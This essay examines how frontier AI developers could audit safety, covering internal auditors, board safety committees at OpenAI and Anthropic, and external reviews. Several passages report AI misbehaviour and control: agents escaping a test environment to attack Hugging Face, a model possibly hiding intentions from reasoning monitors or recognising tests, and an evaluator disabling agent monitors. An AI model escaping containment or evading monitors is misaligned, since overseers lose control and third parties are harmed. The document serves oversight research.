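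| Rule | The safety framework requires the head of safety to sign before internal use of any new model. |
| Evidence and limits | We compared every deployment in the cluster's records with the sign-offs. The cluster kept no records for four days in January. |
| Exposure | Agents used one untested model for 19 days. They could read and change source code but had no internet access. We found no sign of harm in the logs. |
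| Cause | The deployment tool does not check for a sign-off. |
| Rating | High. The company did not know what the model could do when agents started using it. |
| Recommendation | Change the tool so that it refuses to launch a model without a sign-off. |
| Management response | Management accepts the facts and disputes the rating. It proposes a reminder to staff. |
| Owner and deadline | Head of infrastructure, 30 September. |
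| Proof of closure | Auditors try to launch a test model without a sign-off, and the tool refuses. They then find no missing sign-offs over the next three months. |
| Decision needed | Should management change the tool, or is a reminder enough? |

The auditor should give the paper directly to the committee. If the chief executive's office condensed it into one line on a risk dashboard, such as "37 of 40 deployments compliant", the line would be accurate, but most directors would move on to the next item.

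Without the decision at the bottom, the committee might "note" the finding and leave executives to settle the disagreement among themselves.

### What directors should hear at once

If the untested model is still running when the auditor discovers it, she should tell the executive who can switch it off and phone the committee chair the same day. The full paper can follow once she has checked the details.

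The Standards don't say how many hours she has, so the committee should agree on a list with her in advance. It could include:

- a model running without safeguards that the framework requires
- signs that someone has stolen model weights
- an executive knowingly overriding a safety decision
- anyone blocking an audit or deleting records
- evidence that someone has misled the board or a regulator about a safety control

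If the problem concerns the chief executive, the auditor should be able to call the chair before speaking to the chief executive. The two small variants and any overdue fixes can go in the quarterly paper, because a chair who gets an urgent call about every missing form will soon stop treating the calls as urgent.

### If executives dispute the finding

Executives might dispute the facts, the rating or the proposed fix. Factual disputes are usually the easiest to settle, because the auditor can check the records again. Under the Standards, she has to try to reach an understanding with the executives, but she doesn't have to change her results unless there is a valid reason. If they still disagree, there must be a way for both sides to state their positions in the final report.

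In the example, the head of research refuses to change the deployment tool because the change would slow down experiments. He would rather send the reminder. The auditor thinks this leaves too much risk, since people forgot the rule last time and will probably forget it again. She takes the matter to the chief executive, who sides with the head of research, so she now has to take it to the audit committee.

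The directors hear from both of them and then meet the auditor alone. They can tell the chief executive to change the tool, or accept the risk and record their reasons. They might also choose a compromise, such as letting small variants through automatically while blocking any new model. The auditor can advise whether the compromise would fix the problem, but she shouldn't design it, because she will have to test it later.

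On 30 September the head of infrastructure reports that he has finished the work. The auditor tries to launch a test model without a sign-off, and it runs, because the engineers changed the main tool but forgot an older one that some researchers still use. If the company had closed the finding based on his report, the directors would have believed the problem was fixed. Instead, the finding stays open. If he then misses a second deadline, the chief audit executive has to consider whether management has in effect accepted the risk by doing nothing, which would bring the matter back to the committee.

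### Somewhere to take a warning

An audit can miss things that an engineer sees every day. Schuett suggests internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who don't work for the research lead or senior management. The auditors could take his case to the board and advise him on how to protect himself. Confidentiality is less of a problem than it would be with a journalist or an outside body, because the information stays in the company. That matters if details of a dangerous capability could help someone cause harm.

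Auditors could also investigate the claim. California's reporting channel will bring staff concerns to directors every quarter, but the directors will still have to work out who is right. An auditor can read the test logs and interview other engineers before the board has to choose between the engineer and his boss.

Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit. It also depends on trust, and a separate reporting line may not reassure an engineer who sees the auditor having lunch with the research lead every week. Developers would still need to give staff who don't trust anyone inside the company a way to reach someone outside it.

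### The objections about friction and expertise

Internal audit takes up busy people's time and can delay a release. Schuett gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released after six months of safety research, risk assessment and changes. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods, and that repeating the work could have added weeks or months. A developer that fears losing its lead would see this delay as a serious drawback.

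He replies that the delay could be in the company's own interest. His example is Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an audit of bioweapons safeguards would not have caught a factual mistake in a product demo. A company could also profit greatly from a rushed release while other people bear the risk.

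Most audits don't need to delay a launch. The auditor in the example reviewed six months of past deployments without interrupting anyone's experiment. System-level audits are also mostly separate from the release process. Model-level audits cause the most delay, but Gomez and colleagues note that many developers already fit external model tests into their releases, so some of that disruption already exists. Stopping a launch when the safeguards don't work is the reason to have auditors.

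The shortage of people who know both auditing and frontier models is a harder objection to answer. Schuett also found no established method for auditing frontier AI. Developers could train auditors in AI or train AI governance specialists in auditing, and he recommends a mix of both. Auditors could also use AI tools to search logs and documents, but someone would have to check the tools. Using the developer's newest model to audit itself would be a problem, because the audit would depend on the system it was meant to check.

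The shortage affects some audits more than others. With persistence and access to the right records, a good bank auditor could match 40 deployments to 37 sign-offs in her first month, but she could not judge whether the hacking tests were any good. A developer could start auditing its governance and many of its systems now, while it hires or borrows specialists for the models. For a while, the committee would have to accept knowing much more about whether people followed the rules than about whether the rules were good enough.

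### Which developers have internal audit of safety?

It is unclear which frontier developers, if any, had an internal audit function covering safety in late 2026. Schuett, and Gomez and colleagues, found little sign of such work in 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence from outside a company doesn't rule out such work inside it. A large listed company such as Alphabet or Meta will normally have internal auditors for its accounts and operations, but those auditors may never have looked at a capability test.

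Some developers have had teams that do part of an internal auditor's job. Schuett mentions Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose task is to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail, as well as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. He doesn't count any of these as internal audit.

The White House Accord and the EU Code may lead to more such teams. But a company can create an audit team mainly for appearances, and Schuett notes that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the audit finds. Directors could check for this by asking for the team's charter, its list of overdue findings and the name of the person who can dismiss its head.

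## The case for a specialist safety committee

Suppose the chief audit executive reports that a developer's one-hour hacking test is too short. The directors must decide whether the flaw is serious enough to delay a launch. A retired finance chief who could spot a doubtful revenue figure in minutes may not know how to judge that.

Supporters of a specialist safety committee want this finding to go to directors who can judge it themselves and stop the release if necessary.

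### Why the audit committee may struggle

Companies choose audit committee members largely for their financial knowledge, partly because stock exchange rules require it. The NYSE requires every member to be financially literate and at least one to have accounting or related financial management expertise, but it doesn't require any member to understand capability tests.

These directors are also busy, because many boards have asked them to oversee cybersecurity and legal compliance as well as the accounts. They will probably postpone dealing with a weak bioweapons filter before they postpone a financial filing, since a late filing causes trouble at once and a weak filter may cause none for years.

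Audit committees usually plan their meetings around financial results, but models don't become ready for release on that schedule. If an audit committee receives an alarming finding, it generally has to persuade the full board or the chief executive to stop the launch. A safety committee with its own power to halt a release could act the same day.

A new safety committee would have less practice working with auditors than an audit committee has, but a machine learning researcher can probably learn to work with them faster than an accountant can learn to judge a hacking test.

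### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction. In September 2024, it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. The chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

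In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, but only on certain terms. Those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) include the following:

- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective approval right over the company's safety and security actions.
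- It can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of its board and committees. He receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it is given about AI safety and security.

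The power to halt a model that is within the thresholds is especially useful because a threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it. Directors who distrusted the one-hour hacking test could stop the release without first proving that the model was dangerous.

Delaware's attorney general also required that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He is an AI alignment researcher who had also worked on model evaluation for the US government, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote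 that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone recruiting for an audit committee would be unlikely to find a candidate with his background and views.

The committee has formally requested two delays, according to Kolter's court testimony, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. Kolter said that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But without knowing which models it delayed or why, outsiders can't tell whether it caught the most serious problems.

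A specialist committee can also become overloaded. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that his committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not just existential ones. Those issues could include a chatbot that harms users' mental health. A crowded agenda might leave little time for the one-hour hacking test.

The California memorandum also leaves unclear how an auditor would bring findings to the safety committee. It provides for a separate Audit & Risk Committee at the company, but gives no auditor the right to report to the safety committee. Kolter could hear an auditor by attending the Audit & Risk Committee's meetings. But the memorandum guarantees him only information that reaches the company's board, so he has no automatic right to see a finding that executives withhold from the board.

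### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divides the work of a safety committee between its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect some of its directors. The Trust is separate from the board, so it isn't a safety committee in the usual sense.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify training or releasing them. In April, version 3.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) gave the Trust a larger part in this process. The Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly.

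According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version by the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report when Anthropic bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger Anthropic's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because executives under competitive pressure will be tempted to argue that someone else would release a similar model anyway.

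The trustees' power to approve reviewers gives them some protection against management choosing a friendly one. But they approve the company's candidate rather than finding their own, and it is unclear from Anthropic's summary of the April change whether reviewers report to them directly. If not, even an excellent reviewer might have to send her conclusions through the people she reviewed.

### Committees at the other developers

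Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have assigned oversight of AI risk to committees that also have other duties. At Google DeepMind, internal councils of executives and safety staff review dangerous capabilities. Alphabet's audit committee sits above them and has overseen company-wide risk. In 2024 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal to write AI oversight into that committee's charter, and the proposal failed. A year later Alphabet agreed to set up a separate risk and compliance committee, but as part of an antitrust settlement. Such a committee could take some work off the audit committee without adding anyone who understands model safety.

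Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI, while its audit committee oversees cybersecurity and the internal auditors. The internal auditors therefore report to a different committee from the one that oversees responsible AI.

Meta's privacy committee is a better model for a safety committee than its audit and risk oversight committee, which has a broad remit. Meta created the privacy committee under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that took effect in 2020. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter, and only the committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, can remove the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. A safety committee could copy both arrangements.

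xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 planned to make designated staff responsible for particular risks, but did not describe a board safety committee. Google, Meta and xAI have since promised an independent board committee under the White House Accord, though an existing committee might qualify.

| Developer | Who oversees AI risk | What they receive, and from whom | Can an auditor reach them directly? |
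|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit | Briefings from executives; the chair also gets the company board's papers | Not guaranteed, but the chair can attend the Audit & Risk Committee |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular briefings from the company | The Trust can request a review and approve the reviewer; direct reporting is unclear |
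| Alphabet | Audit committee, with a separate risk and compliance committee agreed in 2025 | Reports from executives and internal auditors | Yes, at the audit committee, but the auditors may not cover model safety |
| Microsoft | Public policy committee for responsible AI; audit committee for cybersecurity | Reports from executives; internal audit reports go to the audit committee | Yes, at the audit committee; unclear at the public policy committee |
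| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee | Reports from executives and internal auditors | Yes, but the outside assessor's guaranteed route covers only privacy |
| xAI | No board committee described in its 2025 framework | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's committee has the most specialist directors and the clearest power to stop a release. An internal auditor may find it easier to reach directors at Alphabet or Microsoft, but the committee she would speak to there is less likely to understand a capability test.

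### How nuclear utilities do it

Companies that run US nuclear power plants have used specialist review boards, often called "nuclear safety review boards", for decades. A typical board combines senior people from the company with outside experts, who are often retired executives from other utilities.

A 1976 industry standard, ANSI N18.7, shaped many of these boards. It called for at least five members, with only a minority from the plant's own operating staff. Together, the members had to understand subjects such as reactor engineering, chemistry, instruments and radiation safety. An AI developer could similarly look for directors or advisers who together understand model evaluation, computer security, biological weapons and auditing, since it is very unlikely to find one person who is expert in all four.

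The boards review changes that could affect reactor safety, proposed changes to the operating licence, rule violations and serious incidents. They have also traditionally overseen safety audits or reviewed their results, so experts routinely saw the auditors' findings.

A nuclear safety review board usually reports to and advises the chief nuclear officer or another senior executive, who makes the decision. Some utilities, including Constellation and Duke Energy, have a separate committee of directors that oversees nuclear operations. The nuclear example is therefore good support for expert review, but weaker support for giving directors their own power to stop a release.

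Experts can also miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. The damage had built up over several years even though the plant had a review board. Experts who meet a few times a year may know only what the plant's staff have noticed and chosen to report.

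### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts, run in April and May 2023, on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 92 people invited from AI developers, universities and civil society, 51 responded. They rated up to 50 practices from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

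| Practice | Average rating | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | Not stated here |
| Board risk committee | 1.39 | 37 |
| Internal audit | 1.29 | 51 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.39 | 2,285 |

The experts supported both a board risk committee and internal audit, but they rated each practice separately, so we can't tell from the ratings which committee they would have wanted auditors to report to. The 0.1 difference between the ratings is also too small to rank the two practices, especially since 14 fewer people rated the risk committee.

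Schuett and colleagues chose their respondents for expertise in AI safety and governance, and some may have known little about corporate risk management. About a quarter answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. The survey also took place before OpenAI had a safety committee.

### Directors with two jobs

A safety committee is less independent if its members also help run the business it might have to stop. In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain noted that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A director on both boards could approve an ambitious revenue plan and, days later, have to decide whether to halt the model it depends on.

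OpenAI's agreement with California requires the director to ignore shareholders' interests on Thursday. That rule would help in a lawsuit, but she will still remember what she promised on Tuesday. OpenAI must also train directors who sit on both boards in their duties every year, which seems a modest remedy.

Complete separation has a drawback too, because directors who never attend the company's meetings may not hear about a rushed launch until it is too late. Kolter's position is a good compromise because he can listen to the company's directors without having voted for their plans.

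### When executives don't know either

A committee that relies on briefings can miss a danger even if the executives are honest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier warnings:

- In May, agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages. A team noticed but did not understand how important this was.
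- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

The attack followed within days. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee had heard about any of the earlier events.

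An executive can't warn directors about something nobody has understood. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. An auditor might have found this gap in advance by comparing a list of evaluations with a list of monitors, without having to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

The incident also shows that a power covering only releases is too narrow, because the agents did the damage before the company had released the models. OpenAI's committee oversees development as well as deployment, and its approval right extends to safety and security actions in general. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published how it interprets that phrase. A safety committee's charter should state plainly that the committee can stop training, testing and internal use.

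On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

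If the figure is right, five part-time directors could not have investigated every incident themselves. They would have needed staff to decide which were urgent, and someone independent to check a sample of the rest. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The nonprofit has a way to fix this, because the California agreement requires the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The safety committee could ask that board to demand a small audit team for the committee.

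A safety committee could also take more control of outside assessments. OpenAI announced four assessors in November 2026, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. If the safety committee made those choices instead, executives would find it harder to steer assessors away from staff who might give unwelcome answers.

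### Findings that fall between two committees

Adding a safety committee creates a new way for the board to overlook a serious finding. Suppose an auditor discovers that six former contractors can still reach the servers that hold a model's weights, so any of them could copy the model. The audit committee treats this as an ordinary IT access problem and adds it to a list of 40 others. The safety committee never sees the finding because cybersecurity is the audit committee's responsibility.

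Executives can exploit such a gap by sending a finding to whichever committee is likely to be more lenient, or by assuring each committee that the other is dealing with it. At OpenAI, the two committees even belong to different legal entities.

A board could respond in at least three ways:

| Remedy | What it would do for the contractor finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sessions | Both committees hear the auditor together and agree who will follow up | Hard to arrange quickly, and a large group may leave the work to someone else |
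| A shared member | One director sees the finding at the audit committee and alerts the safety committee | Fails if that director is absent or misses its importance |
| One committee receives every audit report | The same directors see every finding and can spot patterns | Recreates the overload, and may put safety findings before people who can't judge them |

A shared member is the easiest remedy, and Kolter's right to attend the company's committee meetings is nearly the same thing. But the safety of the model weights shouldn't depend on one part-time director reading item 23 on a list. Joint sessions are better for a few serious findings, especially if the fix is expensive or the company may have misled investors, but they would be a poor way to handle routine reports.

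The safety committee should receive every audit report on a catastrophic risk control, in full and directly from the auditor, and the audit committee should get a copy. If it's unclear whether a report qualifies, it should go to both. Sending everything to one committee would prevent the most gaps, but it would also give safety directors reports they don't need, such as those on travel expenses.

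The chief audit executive still needs to know who can dismiss her. If each committee controlled half her budget, executives could play the committees against each other. The audit committee could keep responsibility for her appointment, pay and budget, but it would need the safety committee's consent to remove her or cut safety audits from the plan. If the committees disagreed, the independent directors could decide without the chief executive present.

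## The case for auditors and regulators from outside the company

Even if two committees fully protected a chief audit executive, she would still work for the company. It pays her salary, and her colleagues may own shares in it. The directors who read her reports usually owe their duties to the company too. But if someone used a model to help start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be people who had never worked for the company, invested in it, or had a say in how much risk its directors accepted.

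A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a gamble that could kill a million people may look worthwhile even to honest, well-informed directors. An internal auditor can object when executives take more risk than the board allows, but if the board allows too much, she may have nobody else to tell. The public can't easily tell whether an internal auditor is willing to challenge the company, because it rarely sees her reports or how the company treats her.

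Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that internal auditors can have some independence from product teams, but think they can't give credible assurance on their own. People who work closely together may stop voicing doubts. An outsider can challenge them, and an outsider who has seen several developers' controls can notice when a company's are unusually weak. When British and American government institutes tested models before release, they found problems that the developers then fixed.

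They argue that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others mean little to non-experts. Someone independent therefore has to read the confidential material and tell everyone else whether the company's claims are accurate.

### What a frontier AI audit involves

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which an outside party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. Such an auditor could expose a false claim that every model passed the release gate, and could also report that the gate was badly designed.

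The audit should cover the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the danger. The paper calls these mistakes abstraction errors. For example, an auditor might find the flagship chatbot well controlled but overlook a research model with wider permissions. She might also test a version with stricter filters than the one customers use, or approve the security of the public product when the servers holding the model's weights are easier to break into.

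Thoroughness costs time and money, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the one below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
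| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across teams | Problems in whatever she did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, process and decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

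At AAL-1, an auditor of the release gate would run her own hacking tests but largely take the company's word for who signed what. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the release records and check that customers are using the model the company tested. She could then say with some confidence that staff followed the gate's rules for that release.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, while AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year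 for the higher levels. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large developer to stop at AAL-1.

At any level, the auditor should list the conditions her conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and the conclusion should lapse when they no longer hold.

### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

A developer could start with a narrower review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an outsider checks only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. A similar check is the main part of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

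The paper sets out three packages, from which a company can mix and match:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm plus an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm plus several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar papers | Adds internal procedures and staff interviews | Adds direct observation of work, system logs and technical tests |
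| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn key promises into specific checks | Turn them into an extensive set of checks |
| Told to outsiders | That a review took place | Result to the public; summary to key customers, industry bodies and government | Summary to the public; detailed results to the same groups |
| If the company fails | No delay to anything | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until more key areas comply |
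| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle secrets, but few of their staff understand frontier models. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but have less experience with compliance reviews and secrets, so the better assurance packages use both kinds of firm.

Companies' safety frameworks are often vague, which makes them hard to audit. For example, a promise to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after release is hard to grade. A reviewer can more easily check whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case and reviews the threats every quarter.

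The board and senior management would generally receive a detailed report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive a similar one, and other employees could read a lightly redacted copy under a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues would also give the full report to regulators in some cases, and would have the auditor attest that any public summary is fair. Homewood and colleagues leave open whether the company or the reviewer delivers the report to directors, but a sensible board would insist on getting it from the reviewer.

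The minimalist package would do little to help a board facing a dangerous launch. The company could discover that it had broken its own framework and still release the model the next day. Even in the stronger packages, the company chooses the key areas and may decide which findings it agrees with. Still, according to the paper, leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in a first review, and annual reviews with staff interviews would be a real improvement over no reviews.

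### Two reviews of one risk report

In 2025, Anthropic tried combining internal and external review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) described the reviews as a pilot for a possible future accountability process. Its policy did not yet require such a report for this model, so the reviewers were under less pressure than they would be before a disputed launch.

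The internal reviewers came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. According to Anthropic's account in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, they had all the information the report's authors had, checked the facts and did their own analysis of many results. They disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, also agreed. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work, in which METR read the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and some of the evidence behind Anthropic's judgement of the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

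Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises what the model writes there, it may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that such training pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

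METR's final review still listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR mainly worried that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals or recognise a test by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning. METR considered this unlikely to create a serious risk, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

There was also a lot METR couldn't check. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

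The public saw less than either reviewer. Anthropic redacted details of how it trains models, filters training data and measures differences between model generations, as well as the status of some internal research. METR thought these redactions were reasonable. METR could not publish the checklist answers, and Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

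Two favourable reviews give more assurance than one, but these two were not fully independent. METR had read a draft of the internal review and worked mostly from evidence that Anthropic held and chose to share. If the underlying data had been wrong, both reviewers could have made the same mistake.

### Later reviews

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed several of the supporting claims. METR read five passages that were redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had also let its stress-testing team and its technical employees more broadly read the redacted text, which gives staff a chance to notice if the company has told an outsider something false.

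In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research. It published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences between them. Directors can use such a record to see which criticisms led to changes.

METR also ran a pilot with several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

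### Evaluators who work inside the company

External reviewers can learn more by working inside the company. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. A reviewer who only read documents would probably have missed both findings.

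In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in doing so. On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts and was committed to embedding outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

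An embedded evaluator works alongside the company's staff but has an outside employer. She can attend meetings and follow up on an odd remark the same afternoon. But she depends on the company for access to its buildings and systems, and after a year of working closely with its staff, she may find it harder to write a harsh report. Rotating evaluators would help keep them from growing too close to the staff. To protect her access, her contract should say that only the safety committee can remove her or restrict it. OpenAI's later arrangement reportedly lets the company approve many of the assessors.

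### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's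 intellectual property.

OpenAI rejected this account. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. OpenAI later said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss individual cases.

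The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't know how to avoid doing the same, so their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

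A developer could reduce this problem by giving each contact written rules on what they may share. Before dismissing a contact for breaking those rules, the developer could show the evidence to the safety committee. Directors would then hear both accounts before the outside evaluator lost its main source.

### Who hires, pays and can dismiss the auditor

Outside auditors may have their own reasons to please the company. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. Under the White House Accord, the developer hires the auditor.

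Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the audit's result, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still worry about the next contract. They suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and no direct shareholdings for lead auditors. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, a limit that would be hard to meet in an industry with so few clients. Brundage and colleagues want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay.

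In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors were hired and paid in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors. For about half the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. An auditor's honesty can evidently depend a great deal on who hires her, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone, and smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

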